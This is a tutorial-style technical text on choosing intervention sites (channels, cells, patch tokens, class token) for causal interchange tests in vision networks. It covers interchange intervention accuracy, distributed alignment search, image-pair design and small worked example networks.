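# Where to intervene in vision networks: channels, image positions, patch tokens and the class token

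## The test and the places where it can be applied

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a label. Suppose one such network labels a photograph of buildings with a car parked in front "street", and someone wants to know whether it used the concept "car wheel" to reach that label. It could instead have relied on the grey of the asphalt. To test this, an experimenter overwrites the part of the network's internal state that supposedly carries the wheel with what the network computes on another photograph that has no wheel. The experimenter then lets the rest of the computation run and checks whether the label changes in the way it should if wheels matter. This is stronger evidence than finding information about wheels inside the network, because a network can hold information that doesn't affect its output.

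The experimenter still has to choose which part to overwrite. Information about the wheel might be in a few of the network's learned filters, in the corner of the image where the car stands, or in a summary of the whole picture. A test that overwrites the wrong part can fail even when the network does use wheels. The *intervention site* is the part that the experimenter replaces, including the layer it belongs to. The available sites depend on the network's design, and two designs matter here.

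### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. This produces a grid of responses that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a filter that detects circles anywhere in the image. Such a filter would respond equally to a wheel on the left of the photograph and one on the right.

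Stacking the response grids of a layer's many filters gives the layer's *feature map* $F \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times W \times C}$, a block of numbers with height $H$, width $W$ and depth $C$. One filter's responses over the whole image form a *channel*, and one spatial position with all its channels is a *cell*. (Some authors use "feature map" for a single channel.) The next layer applies its filters to this block much as the first layer applies its filters to the image.

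*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of convolutional networks, of which the fifty-layer ResNet-50 is a convenient example. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, its feature maps shrink in area and gain channels from stage to stage, going from 56 × 56 × 256 to 28 × 28 × 512, 14 × 14 × 1024 and finally 7 × 7 × 2048. The last map has 49 cells of 2048 values each, or 100,352 values in total. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but its content depends on a wider area because the 3 × 3 filters in earlier layers combine neighbouring cells.

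To get from the last map to a label, the network averages each channel over the 49 cells and takes a weighted sum of the averages for every possible label $k$:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} F_{ijc}, \qquad \text{score}_k = b_k + \sum_{c} w_{kc}\, z_c .$$

The averaging, known as pooling, discards position, so a strong wheel response at the bottom left gives the same $z_c$ as an equally strong one at the top right. Both steps are also linear, so each cell of the last map contributes separately to the score for "street", and an experimenter who replaces six cells there can calculate the change in the score by hand. The effect of replacing cells at earlier layers is not this simple to calculate.

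The shortcuts in ResNet-50 also affect where a replacement should go. Its building blocks compute $y = G(x) + x$, where $G(x)$ is the output of the block's filters and $x$ is the block's input, carried forward by the shortcut. Overwriting only $G(x)$ leaves the original $x$ in the sum, so information about the old image's wheel may still reach later layers. Overwriting $y$, after the addition, prevents this.

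### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture previously used mostly for text, to images. The network cuts the image into squares, flattens each square into a list of numbers and maps that list linearly to a vector of fixed width $D$, called a *patch token*. It adds a learned vector to each patch token to encode the square's position, and puts one extra vector, the *class token*, which belongs to no image region, at the front of the sequence. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patch tokens. The common model ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels and a width of 768, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens, and each layer holds 197 tokens of 768 values, or 151,296 numbers. At 384 × 384 pixels, the size used for most of the paper's fine-tuning,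 the same model has 577 tokens.

The tokens pass through twelve blocks, and each block has two parts. In the first, attention, every token yields a query, a key and a value (three vectors that the network computes from it by learned linear maps). The weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

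ViT-B/16 runs twelve such operations in parallel, each with vectors of width $D_h = 64$. The second part of the block is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Both parts have shortcut connections around them, as in ResNet-50.

Tokens therefore exchange information only through attention. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so anything it holds about a particular image came through attention. After the last block, the network computes the label from the class token alone, so replacing patch tokens at that point cannot change the label, whatever they encode. In ResNet-50, all 49 cells of the last map still contribute to the label. The blocks apply the same operations to the class token and the patch tokens, but the two behave differently. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the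 normalisation step before attention brings the similarity between them close to zero.

### The interchange intervention and its score

The experiment on the street photograph needs a prediction to compare with. A *concept-level causal model* supplies it. In the definition of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values, together with a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from others. For the street example two concept variables will do: $W$, which is 1 if a car wheel is visible, and $B$, which is 1 if a building front is. The mechanism for the output could be

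$$Y = W \wedge B,$$

so the model predicts "street" when both are present. This is a guess about the network, and it can be wrong about the network even if it describes streets well.

The *alignment* connects the guess to the network by assigning an intervention site to each concept variable and specifying how states of that site translate into values of the variable. Nobody knows in advance which pattern of numbers means "wheel", but Geiger and colleagues show that for this kind of test, the translation follows from the choice of sites and the concept values of the input images. A state counts as "wheel present" if the network produced it on an image with a wheel. This construction fails if two images produce the same state at the site but differ in the concept, in which case the site does not carry the concept.

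Now the test itself. The image that the network is processing is the *base* $b$, and the image that supplies the replacement is the *source* $s$. Write $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the concept-level causal model, and $Z$ for the site aligned with $W$. An *interchange intervention*, which many researchers know as activation patching, runs the network on $b$ while holding $Z$ at the value it takes on $s$. The same operation on the concept-level model holds $W$ at its value for $s$ and leaves $B$ alone:

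$$\mathcal{N}_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{H}_{W \leftarrow W(s)}(b) = W(s) \wedge B(b).$$

If the base has a building front and no wheel, and the source has a wheel, the concept-level model predicts that the swap turns "not street" into "street". The test is whether the network's output changes in the same way.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the logic with arithmetic in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two at some location. On the base (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. If the location holds the partial sum, replacing its state with the one from the source (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is right for neither input. They also show why reading information out of a network is weaker evidence than intervening on it. In a small adding network they build,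 one hidden unit holds exactly the sum of the first two inputs. A classifier trained to read that sum from the unit (a probe) would score perfectly, but the output weights multiply the unit by zero, so intervening on it doesn't change the output.

A single pair of images proves little, and the usual score is the share of interventions on which network and concept-level model agree. This is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). Over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of base–source pairs,

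$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{W \leftarrow W(s)}(b)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ translates the network's labels into the outputs of the concept-level model, here "street" and "not street". When base and source are always the same image, the swap does nothing and IIA reduces to how often the two models agree on ordinary inputs. An IIA of 100% over all possible interventions of this kind would make the concept-level model an exact, if simplified, account of the network under that alignment.

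### Distributed alignment search

So far the site has been a set of individual numbers in the network, some channels perhaps, or some tokens. There is no guarantee that a network keeps its concepts apart in that way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the difficulty on a network small enough to run by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and computes their conjunction. They can stand here for the wheel and the building front. The hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees,

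$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and the output is "street" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The network gets all four inputs right.

We align the wheel with $h_1$ and the building front with $h_2$. The base image has a building front and no wheel, (0, 1), and its hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94). The source image has both, (1, 1), and its hidden state is (0.60, 1.28). The concept-level model predicts "street" after the wheel is swapped. But putting the source's $h_1$ into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network still outputs "not street". The two disagree because $h_1$ encodes a bit of the building front as well as the wheel.

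This is the only failure among the sixteen combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 15 out of 16, or 94%. That figure overstates how good the alignment is, because the concept-level model predicts no change for most of the combinations. Only four are *informative pairs*, where the swap should change the output, and the network matches the concept-level model on three of them.

Geiger and colleagues propose *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for a better set of axes. In the example, DAS rotates both hidden states by −20 degrees, which turns the base's state into (0, 1) and the source's into (1, 1). It then replaces only the base's first coordinate with the source's, giving (1, 1), and rotates the result back by 20 degrees to get (0.60, 1.28). When the network continues from this state, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "street". The network now agrees with the concept-level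 model on all sixteen pairs. This shows that it has a clean wheel variable along a direction at an angle to its units' axes.

For a state vector of $d$ numbers the same three steps use an orthogonal matrix $R$ of size $d \times d$ and a chosen number $k$ of rotated coordinates to swap. If $P_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new state is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big((I - P_k)\,R\,h_b + P_k\,R\,h_s\big) = h_b + R^{\top} P_k R\,(h_s - h_b).$$

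In the second form, the base's state takes the source's values along $k$ directions and keeps its own along the rest. With $R$ equal to the identity, this is an ordinary swap of $k$ units, and with $k = d$ it replaces the whole vector. In a real network nobody knows the angle beforehand, so DAS learns $R$ by gradient descent, minimizing the gap between the network's output after the swap and the output that the concept-level model predicts. The network's weights stay frozen, and the experimenter chooses $k$ and the layer.

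DAS can do much better than a search among single units. On a task about whether pairs of objects match, it reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best group of units reached 0.60. But the search is flexible enough that it can also find structure the network hasn't learned. With a large enough hidden layer, it raised the score even on an untrained network.

The size of the matrix $R$ also limits how much of a layer DAS can search at once. For one token of ViT-B/16, $R$ has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000. Treating all 197 tokens of a layer as a single vector would require about 23 billion entries. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on only the class token of a language model, citing the size of the matrix. In practice, someone using DAS on a vision network first chooses which positions to work on, and the method finds directions within them.

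### Two meanings of "distributed"

Writers call a concept "distributed" when it occupies many places in the image, and also when it involves many of the numbers kept at each place, so the two are easy to confuse. Here, a concept is *spatially local* if the state carrying it lies in few image positions and *spread* if it lies in many. It is *concentrated* if that state lies in few channels or directions and *distributed* if it lies in many. All four combinations are possible, and the table illustrates what each would look like.

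| | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Spatially local** | A wheel, carried by one circle-detecting channel in the few cells that cover it | The colour of a small object, carried by a mixture of many channels in the tokens that cover it |
| **Spread** | Brickwork, carried by one texture channel that is active in most cells of a building front | "Kitchen", pieced together from cupboards, tiles and a hob in different cells and different channels |

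Experiments have addressed both questions, but seldom together. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) is close to the top right corner. It uses DAS to look for shape and colour in a ViT-B/16, on images where each object fills exactly four patch tokens, and applies one learned intervention shared by all four. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) belongs in the bottom row. It studies models that take images together with text, where replacing a single token fails because visual information spreads over many image tokens.

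Whether a concept is concentrated or distributed depends on whether we count directions or units. In the small network above, the wheel lies along a single direction that involves both units, so it is concentrated in terms of directions but distributed in terms of units. Saying that a concept is distributed therefore means little without specifying which of the two was counted.

The usual sites test different things because each involves different assumptions about these two questions. Replacing one channel of ResNet-50's last map overwrites 49 numbers, one in every cell, while replacing one cell overwrites 2048 numbers, all at one position. An experimenter who swaps a channel assumes that the concept is concentrated in few channels, wherever it is in the image, and one who swaps a cell assumes that it is local, however many channels carry it. If the wheel is local but distributed across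 channels, the channel test will fail and the cell test may well succeed, on the same network and the same pair of images.

### The hypothesis

A *local concept*, such as a wheel, applies to a bounded region of the image. A *global concept*, such as "kitchen" or the number of chairs, applies to the image as a whole. The hypothesis under test is that local concepts allow clean abstractions while global ones become diffuse. Roughly, a concept is clean if swapping a small site, with few positions and few directions, gives the predicted output on nearly all informative pairs. It is diffuse if the score becomes reasonably high only as the site grows towards the whole layer.

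Enlarging the site does not isolate a concept that is spread across units, because a larger site also carries other information. Replacing an entire layer makes the network output what it outputs on the source. In the two-unit example, swapping the whole layer agrees with the concept-level model on 12 of the 16 pairs, fewer than the misaligned swap of $h_1$ alone, because it transfers the building front along with the wheel.

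There is good reason to expect the hypothesis to hold. For a wheel, the obvious first place to intervene is the cells or patch tokens that cover it (its *support mask*), whereas the only such mask for a kitchen is the full image.

There are also reasons to doubt it. Information can move away from the position where it entered the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads draw on most of the image even in the lowest layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in a counting transformer, inserting the token of an additional object changed the predicted count only in early layers. A wheel may therefore have a local site in earlier layers and lose it in later ones. Both networks also gather information from the whole image in one place before assigning a label: ResNet-50 in 2048 averages, and ViT-B/16 in one class token of 768 values. A global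 concept such as "kitchen" could therefore be diffuse across the 196 patch tokens but compactly represented in the class token.

If wheels score higher than kitchens when patch tokens are swapped, the difference may reflect something about the network, or only that patch tokens suit wheels better. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing both concepts at both the patch tokens and the class token, in the same network and with the same number of swapped directions.

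## Writing the concept model and choosing image pairs

Before comparing the concepts of a wheel and a kitchen, an experimenter needs a concept-level causal model for each concept and image pairs on which that causal model's predictions could fail. The model and the image pairs are both harder to produce for the kitchen.

### Stating the model

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which is mainly about training networks to follow a causal model, includes a compact example of a concept-level model. Each image shows four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the correct answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The causal model has one variable for the identity of each digit and one for the output. It takes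 the identities from the dataset's labels, so it covers only what happens to them after the digits are recognised, not how a network recognises them.

A model for a car wheel can likewise leave unspecified how the wheel is recognized. An annotator sets $W$ by looking at the photograph, using a written rule for doubtful cases such as bicycle wheels, and the model then computes $Y = W \wedge B$. This gives a prediction for every pair of images, including pairs where the output should not change. For example, if the base image has no building front, putting in a wheel should leave the output at "not street".

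A concept model for kitchens needs a second concept that should stay the same during the swap. Suppose the model has only one concept, with $K = 1$ if the photograph shows a kitchen, and its output is $Y = K$. Swapping a whole layer would then score perfectly in any network that classifies kitchens correctly, so the test would be nearly useless. The experimenter could use a network that also classifies whether a person is in the room, $P$, and have the model predict the pair $(K, P)$. A swap then fails if it changes $P$ to match the source image along with $K$.

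It also helps to say what makes a room a kitchen, for example

$$K = \mathbb{1}[\text{cupboards} + \text{hob} + \text{sink} \geq 2].$$

This version predicts that removing the hob from a room with all three leaves the label unchanged, while $Y = K$ predicts nothing about hobs. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports a case in which a scene label did depend on components. A ResNet-18 labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. In each of two trials, the experimenters removed one concept from the network's internal state, which didn't change the label, then added another, which changed it to "apartment building" (22% confidence) in one trial and "runway" (57%) in the other. A single photograph is little evidence of how common such dependence is.

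In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues assign different concept variables to sites that don't overlap. An alignment by image position therefore cannot include both a scene and its parts, because the cells that cover a hob, for example, are also among those that cover the kitchen. An alignment by channel might include both.

### What a pair should differ in

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) defines a counterfactual pair as two inputs that differ in the value of one concept and agree in all others. Such minimal pairs are good for finding where a network keeps a concept, but bad for showing that a site carries nothing else. If the base and source images differ only in the wheel, replacing the whole layer gives the predicted label, and so does replacing any site that holds both the wheel and the building front. To detect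 such sites, some pairs must also differ in the building front.

In a crossed set, the experimenter makes four versions of each street photograph, showing both the wheel and the building front, only the wheel, only the building front, or neither. The experimenter then uses all sixteen ordered pairs. A site that carries both concepts will fail on the pair whose base has only the building front and whose source has only the wheel. The concept-level model predicts "street" for that pair, but the intervention gives the network the wheel and removes the building front.

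Photographs rarely come in such sets. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that even a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 usually also differ in style and stroke width. They approximate counterfactual pairs by computing an embedding (the network's final summary vector) for every image and matching the 2s to the 3s so that the total distance between paired embeddings is as small as possible. This assumes that images with similar embeddings are also similar in the concepts that should stay fixed. It is also somewhat circular for an intervention test, because the choice of test pairs depends on embeddings from the network being tested.

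Their results give a reason to collect pairs from several settings. They studied 46 vision networks and asked whether a change such as "clean to dirty" moves the embedding in a consistent direction. Within a single setting, such as carpets or kitchens, the consistency was above chance in 99.5% of the combinations of network and setting. A direction from one setting fitted another in only 51.8% of cases, and in only 18.3% for "dry to wet". A rotation learned with DAS on dirty carpets may therefore not work on dirty kitchens.

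### Rendering, compositing and inpainting

Rendering gives the most control over how the images in a pair differ. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to produce street images that are identical except for one property. In some sets a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is present or absent, and in others there are zero to four of them. Others vary which side of the road a pedestrian walks on, or which way a bicycle faces. The objects appear at distances from 5 to 50 metres, in up to ten towns and in varied weather, with 500 images per class and distance. The researchers trained probes on these images and tested them on separate towns, but the same images could also serve as bases and sources.

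Even here, some things change along with the concept. A pedestrian covers up part of the background. Four barrels take up more of the image than one, so a network that responds to the area they cover could look like one that counts them. A network trained on photographs may also process rendered streets differently from real ones. Some researchers randomise the unwanted properties instead of holding them constant, as *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) does with floor colour, wall colour, size and orientation in pictures of simple shapes. This removes their correlation with the concept across the whole set, but the two images in any single pair still differ in several ways.

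In compositing, the experimenter cuts the foreground out of a real photograph and pastes it onto another background. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used two datasets built this way: Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, and UrbanCars, which shows cars with a background and an additional object. They kept the bird or the car fixed and removed or replaced one of the other components. The outline of the cut-out then provides the support mask without extra work. But cut edges and mismatched lighting can give a network cues that natural photographs don't have, and replacing land with water also changes the horizon and the colours.

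Wang and Lu discard pairs in which the removal failed, other content changed or the editing left conspicuous traces. They also discard pairs in which the removal has little effect on the network. With $z_c(x)$ the network's score for its predicted label $c$ on image $x$, and $x^{\setminus q}$ the same image without the cue $q$, they keep a pair only if

$$z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}) \geq \tau_{\text{rel}},$$

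where $\tau_{\text{rel}}$ is a threshold they choose. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) filters in a similar way, and separately for each model: an edited pair enters the intervention experiments only if the model already tells the safe version from the unsafe one. Such a filter makes sense when the question is where the network keeps a concept that it uses. The resulting score says nothing about the discarded images, though. If half of the kitchen pairs drop out and hardly any wheel pairs do, comparing the two scores is misleading unless the experimenter reports the losses.

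Inpainting erases a region and has a generative model fill it in. Related editors follow a written instruction and don't need a mask. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* describes experiments with the instruction "change the fur color to black" on photographs of cats and dogs. The fur edits worked well enough to reveal which classifiers had learned to rely on fur colour, but the paper also shows two attempts to change the background that failed under every setting tried. On ten images where the researchers had verified the edits, the effects were generally larger than the average over all images, which suggests that failed edits lower the average measured effect.

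The experimenter also has limited control over what the generator puts in. A generator that removes a wheel has to draw something in its place, which might be asphalt or a kind of car body the classifier has never seen. The generator may also alter pixels elsewhere, so the two images are worth comparing outside the edited region before the pair is used.

All three methods work better for a wheel than for a kitchen because a wheel takes up a distinct part of the image. The experimenter can change what is inside its outline and leave the rest of the street alone. Turning a kitchen into a bedroom means replacing the hob, the cupboards and most of what surrounds them, because these things make the room a kitchen. The two images then differ in dozens of concepts across the frame.

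An experimenter could instead pick a room that only just counts as a kitchen and remove its hob. This changes the scene type and almost nothing else. But the difference between the two images is then confined to the few cells that cover the hob, and swapping those cells will probably give the predicted output. "Kitchen" would look like a local concept because of how the experimenter chose the pairs.

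### A four-cell network

A network small enough to count through shows how much the site and the pairs matter. Its feature map has four cells and two binary channels, "wheel" and "grass". The wheel channel can be on only in cell 1. The grass channel is on or off in each cell with equal chance, independently of the others, and so is the wheel. Writing $w$ for the wheel channel in cell 1 and $g_i$ for the grass channel in cell $i$, the output is the pair

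$$(W, F) = \big(w,\; \mathbb{1}[g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 \geq 3]\big).$$

"Field" ($F$) holds when at least three of the four cells contain grass, so it is a global concept. The concept-level model has the variables $W$ and $F$ and outputs both.

Replacing the wheel channel in cell 1 gives the source's $W$ and leaves the base's $F$ unchanged, as predicted, so the IIA is 1.00. Replacing every channel in cell 1 also brings in the source's $g_1$. This changes $F$ when $g_1$ differs between base and source (probability 1/2) and exactly two of the base's other three cells have grass (3/8), so that cell 1 decides whether there is a field. The swap therefore fails on 3/16 of the pairs, and the IIA is 13/16, or 0.81. Minimal pairs, where base and source have the same grass, would not reveal this error, and the IIA would be 1.00.

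For "field", the swap should give the source's $F$ and the base's $W$. Of the 16 grass patterns, one has grass in all four cells and four have it in three, so 5 are fields and 11 are not. Of the $16 \times 16 = 256$ ordered pairs of patterns, $5^2 + 11^2 = 146$ agree on $F$. Making no swap gives the predicted output on these pairs, so it scores 146/256, or 0.57, overall. The other $2 \times 5 \times 11 = 110$ pairs are the informative ones, and making no swap scores 0 on them.

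Now replace the grass channel in cell 1 only. The result depends on the source's $g_1$:

- If it is on, a field needs grass in at least two of the other three cells, which holds for 4 of their 8 patterns. The source's three cells determine the prediction and the base's three determine the output, so the two agree on $4 \times 4 + 4 \times 4 = 32$ of 64 combinations.
- If it is off, a field needs grass in all three other cells, which is 1 pattern of 8. The two agree on $1 \times 1 + 7 \times 7 = 50$ of 64.

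The base's $g_1$, which the swap overwrites, can be on or off in each case, so the total is $2 \times (32 + 50) = 164$ of 256, or 0.64.

The score on informative pairs is the fraction on which the swap changes the output to the predicted value. The swap can do this only if the base has grass in exactly two of cells 2 to 4, which leaves 3 patterns. If the swap turns $g_1$ on, the source must be one of the 4 fields with grass in cell 1, giving $3 \times 4 = 12$ pairs. If it turns $g_1$ off, the source must be one of the 7 patterns that have no grass in cell 1 and are not fields, giving $3 \times 7 = 21$. The total is 33 of 110, or 0.30. The same swap gives the wrong output on 15 uninformative pairs where doing nothing gave the right one, so the number of correct pairs overall is again $146 + 33 - 15 = 164$.

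The same counting for larger sites gives the following scores.

| State replaced when swapping "field" | IIA, all pairs | IIA, informative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146/256 = 0.57 | 0 |
| Grass channel, one cell | 164/256 = 0.64 | 33/110 = 0.30 |
| Grass channel, two cells | 184/256 = 0.72 | 55/110 = 0.50 |
| Grass channel, three cells | 208/256 = 0.81 | 77/110 = 0.70 |
| Grass channel, all four cells | 256/256 = 1.00 | 110/110 = 1.00 |
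| Both channels, all four cells | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Across all pairs, replacing the whole feature map does worse than replacing nothing, because it copies the source's wheel, which is wrong half the time.

This network encodes "field" cleanly in one channel, the grass channel, although the concept is spread over every position in the image. An experimenter who swaps cells one at a time would call the encoding diffuse, even though swapping the whole grass channel gets a perfect score. If the next layer adds up the grass channel's values across positions, much as ResNet-50 averages its channels, a single number represents the concept from there on.

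The choice of pairs could also reverse the conclusion about locality. Suppose the experimenter keeps only the informative pairs whose grass differs in cell 1 alone. Swapping the grass channel in that cell then scores 1.00, so "field" seems to be in cell 1.

Uninformative pairs inflate the score of an "and" network that Geiger and colleagues describe, as they do for the rotated two-input network. Its IIA is 81.25%, because 6 of its 32 possible interventions fail. Only 8 of the 32 are informative, meaning that they should change the output. Working through the network's weights shows that 4 of these 8 fail, so the score on informative pairs is 50%.

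*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of language models, avoids the problem by using only pairs for which the predicted output differs from the original one. Without the other pairs, however, we can't detect damage to outputs that should stay the same, as in the 15 spoiled pairs above. It seems better to keep both kinds of pairs and score them separately. This is easy if each test item records the base, the source, the swapped variable and the predicted output, as in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

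### When the images never separate two concepts

Informative pairs can distinguish two concepts only if the concepts differ in some of the images. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) audited networks on images in which two concepts always coincide. Each image shows three handwritten digits side by side, in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. The first digit is a pointer. When it is small, it selects the second digit, and when it is large, it selects the third. The images are labeled by whether the selected digit is large. In every image that the auditor observes, large digits are red and small ones are green.

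The alignment is easy because a separate small convolutional network reduces each digit to a single bit, and a final network computes the label from the three bits. In the intended concept-level model, each bit encodes whether the digit is large. But it could instead encode whether the digit is red, whether it is both large and red, or whether it is at least one of the two. A log of 5,000 observed images contains no small red digits and no large green ones, so these four options can't be distinguished using the log. With three digits, $4^3 = 64$ candidate models fit it.

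The auditor then edits the images, recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size. Five of the networks had trained only on images where ink colour matched digit size. They classified held-out images of that kind with 100.0% accuracy, and the intended model fitted everything observed. But the intended model mispredicted the networks' output on 52% of the edits that changed at most two of these properties, because the networks had learned to use ink colour instead of size. For example, if the pointer is a red 7 and the right-hand digit is a red 9, and the auditor recolours the 9 green, the intended model still predicts "large" but the network switches to "small".

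The 52% depends heavily on the set of edits. There are 21 edits that change at most two properties. A rule based on size and a rule based on ink disagree on 10 of them if the left and right digits have the same size, and on 12 if they don't. The two cases are about equally common, so the rules disagree on an average of 11 of the 21 edits, or 52%. This should not be read as a typical error rate for concept models. In a version of the task with continuous hues, the corresponding figure was 32%.

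A little variety in the training images made a large difference. When ink and size disagreed for one digit in a hundred, the intended model mispredicted only 6% of the edits, and only 1% when they disagreed for at least one in ten. Adding more images with matching ink didn't help. Ordinary convolutional networks without the three bits, trained on up to 60,000 such images, made no errors on held-out images but still departed from the size rule on half of all single edits. Wheels and streets, or hobs and kitchens, are also correlated in photographs, though less perfectly, so accuracy on ordinary test images can't show which of them a network uses.

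So far the audit has changed only images. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built ten networks that show why interventions inside the network are necessary. In these networks, the pointer's bit correctly encodes the pointer's size for 99.0% of digits with mismatched ink, so probe results would support the intended model. But the output doesn't depend on this bit, because the pointer reaches it through a separate pathway. Flipping the bit therefore leaves the output unchanged, although all 64 candidates predict that the flip selects the other digit.

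The auditing procedure nearly always missed this. To save effort, it tests only interventions for which the remaining candidates predict different results, discards the candidates that predicted wrongly, and stops when the rest all make the same predictions. All candidates made the same assumption about the pointer's bit, so the procedure never tested it. When it could change up to two variables, including the bits, it ended with a wrong model in every run. Twenty more random interventions exposed the error in 93% of these cases. An experimenter who selects pairs to decide between two concept models, say "wheel" and "grey asphalt", should therefore add a batch of random pairs in case the network follows neither.

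## Intervening on convolutional channels

Once the concept-level model and the pairs are ready, the experimenter must choose which numbers to overwrite. In a convolutional network, channels are a natural first choice. Swapping a whole channel isolated "field" in the four-cell network, and researchers have long switched off channels in real scene classifiers. Switching a channel off is a weaker test than swapping it, so those older results need careful interpretation.

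### The procedure

The experimenter chooses a layer and a set $S$ of its channels, runs the network on the base and the source, and builds a mixed feature map. At every position $(i,j)$,

$$F'_{ijc} = \begin{cases} F^{s}_{ijc} & \text{if } c \in S,\\ F^{b}_{ijc} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The network then continues from $F'$, and the scoring works as before. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) uses the same operation to find which channels transmit an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the image computed to mislead the network. Its source is a copy of the base with this perturbation added. Because both images show the same things, the swap doesn't reveal which channels carry a concept.

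In the last map of a ResNet-50, only the channel averages $z_c$ affect the label. With the final layer's weights $w_{kc}$, the swap changes the lead of label $k$ over label $m$ by

$$\Delta = \sum_{c \in S} (w_{kc} - w_{mc})\,(z^{s}_c - z^{b}_c).$$

The interventions on ResNet-50 in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) include swapping only a channel's average or only the variation around it. Swapping the variation just before the pooling step can't change the label, because the average stays the same.

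At earlier layers, the spatial pattern matters. A swapped wheel channel is active where the wheel was in the source image, which may be sky in the base image, and the next layer's filters combine it with whatever the other channels contain there. Rendered or inpainted pairs with the same layout avoid this problem. The older networks AlexNet and VGG-16 have it even at their last feature map, because they pass that map to layers with separate weights for each position instead of averaging it.

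Choosing $S$ by trying every possibility is hopeless, since there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 channels out of 512. An experimenter can rank channels by how well they match the concept's location in images, or by how much damage their removal does. Geiger and colleagues designed DAS partly to replace such searches with gradient descent. To use it on channels, the experimenter applies one rotation $R$ to the channel values of every cell:

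$$h'_{ij} = h^{b}_{ij} + R^{\top}P_kR\,(h^{s}_{ij} - h^{b}_{ij}).$$

Because this is the same linear operation in every cell, doing it before averaging gives the same result as doing it once on the averages. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has 512 channels in its last map, so $R$ has about 262,000 entries. If $R$ instead acted on all 49 cells of the map as one long vector, it would have about 629 million.

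### What a channel swap can express

A channel swap suits a concept such as "there is a car wheel somewhere in the image". Suppose a wheel channel has the value 6 in every cell that a wheel covers and 0 elsewhere. The base is a photograph without a wheel, which the network labels "courtyard" because "street" scores 1.0 lower. The wheel channel's weight for "street" is 1.5 higher than its weight for "courtyard". If the source's wheel covers 8 of the 49 cells, the swap raises the channel's average from 0 to 48/49, or about 0.98. This raises the score of "street" relative to "courtyard" by 1.47, so the label changes to "street" regardless of where the wheel was in the source.

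If the wheel in the source image covers only 2 cells, the swap adds 0.37 and the label stays "courtyard". The concept-level model predicts "street" in both cases, because its variable $W$ records only whether a wheel is visible. The channel also encodes how much of the image the wheel fills, so pairs with small wheels can lower the IIA even if the network has a good wheel channel.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applies the final layer to each cell separately, as well as to the average, to show how much evidence the averaging can hide. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 labelled 80.3% of the validation images correctly. In 94.3% of all validation images, the correct class had the highest score in at least one cell covering the object. The second criterion is easier to meet because most objects cover several cells and only one of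 those cells has to score the correct class highest.

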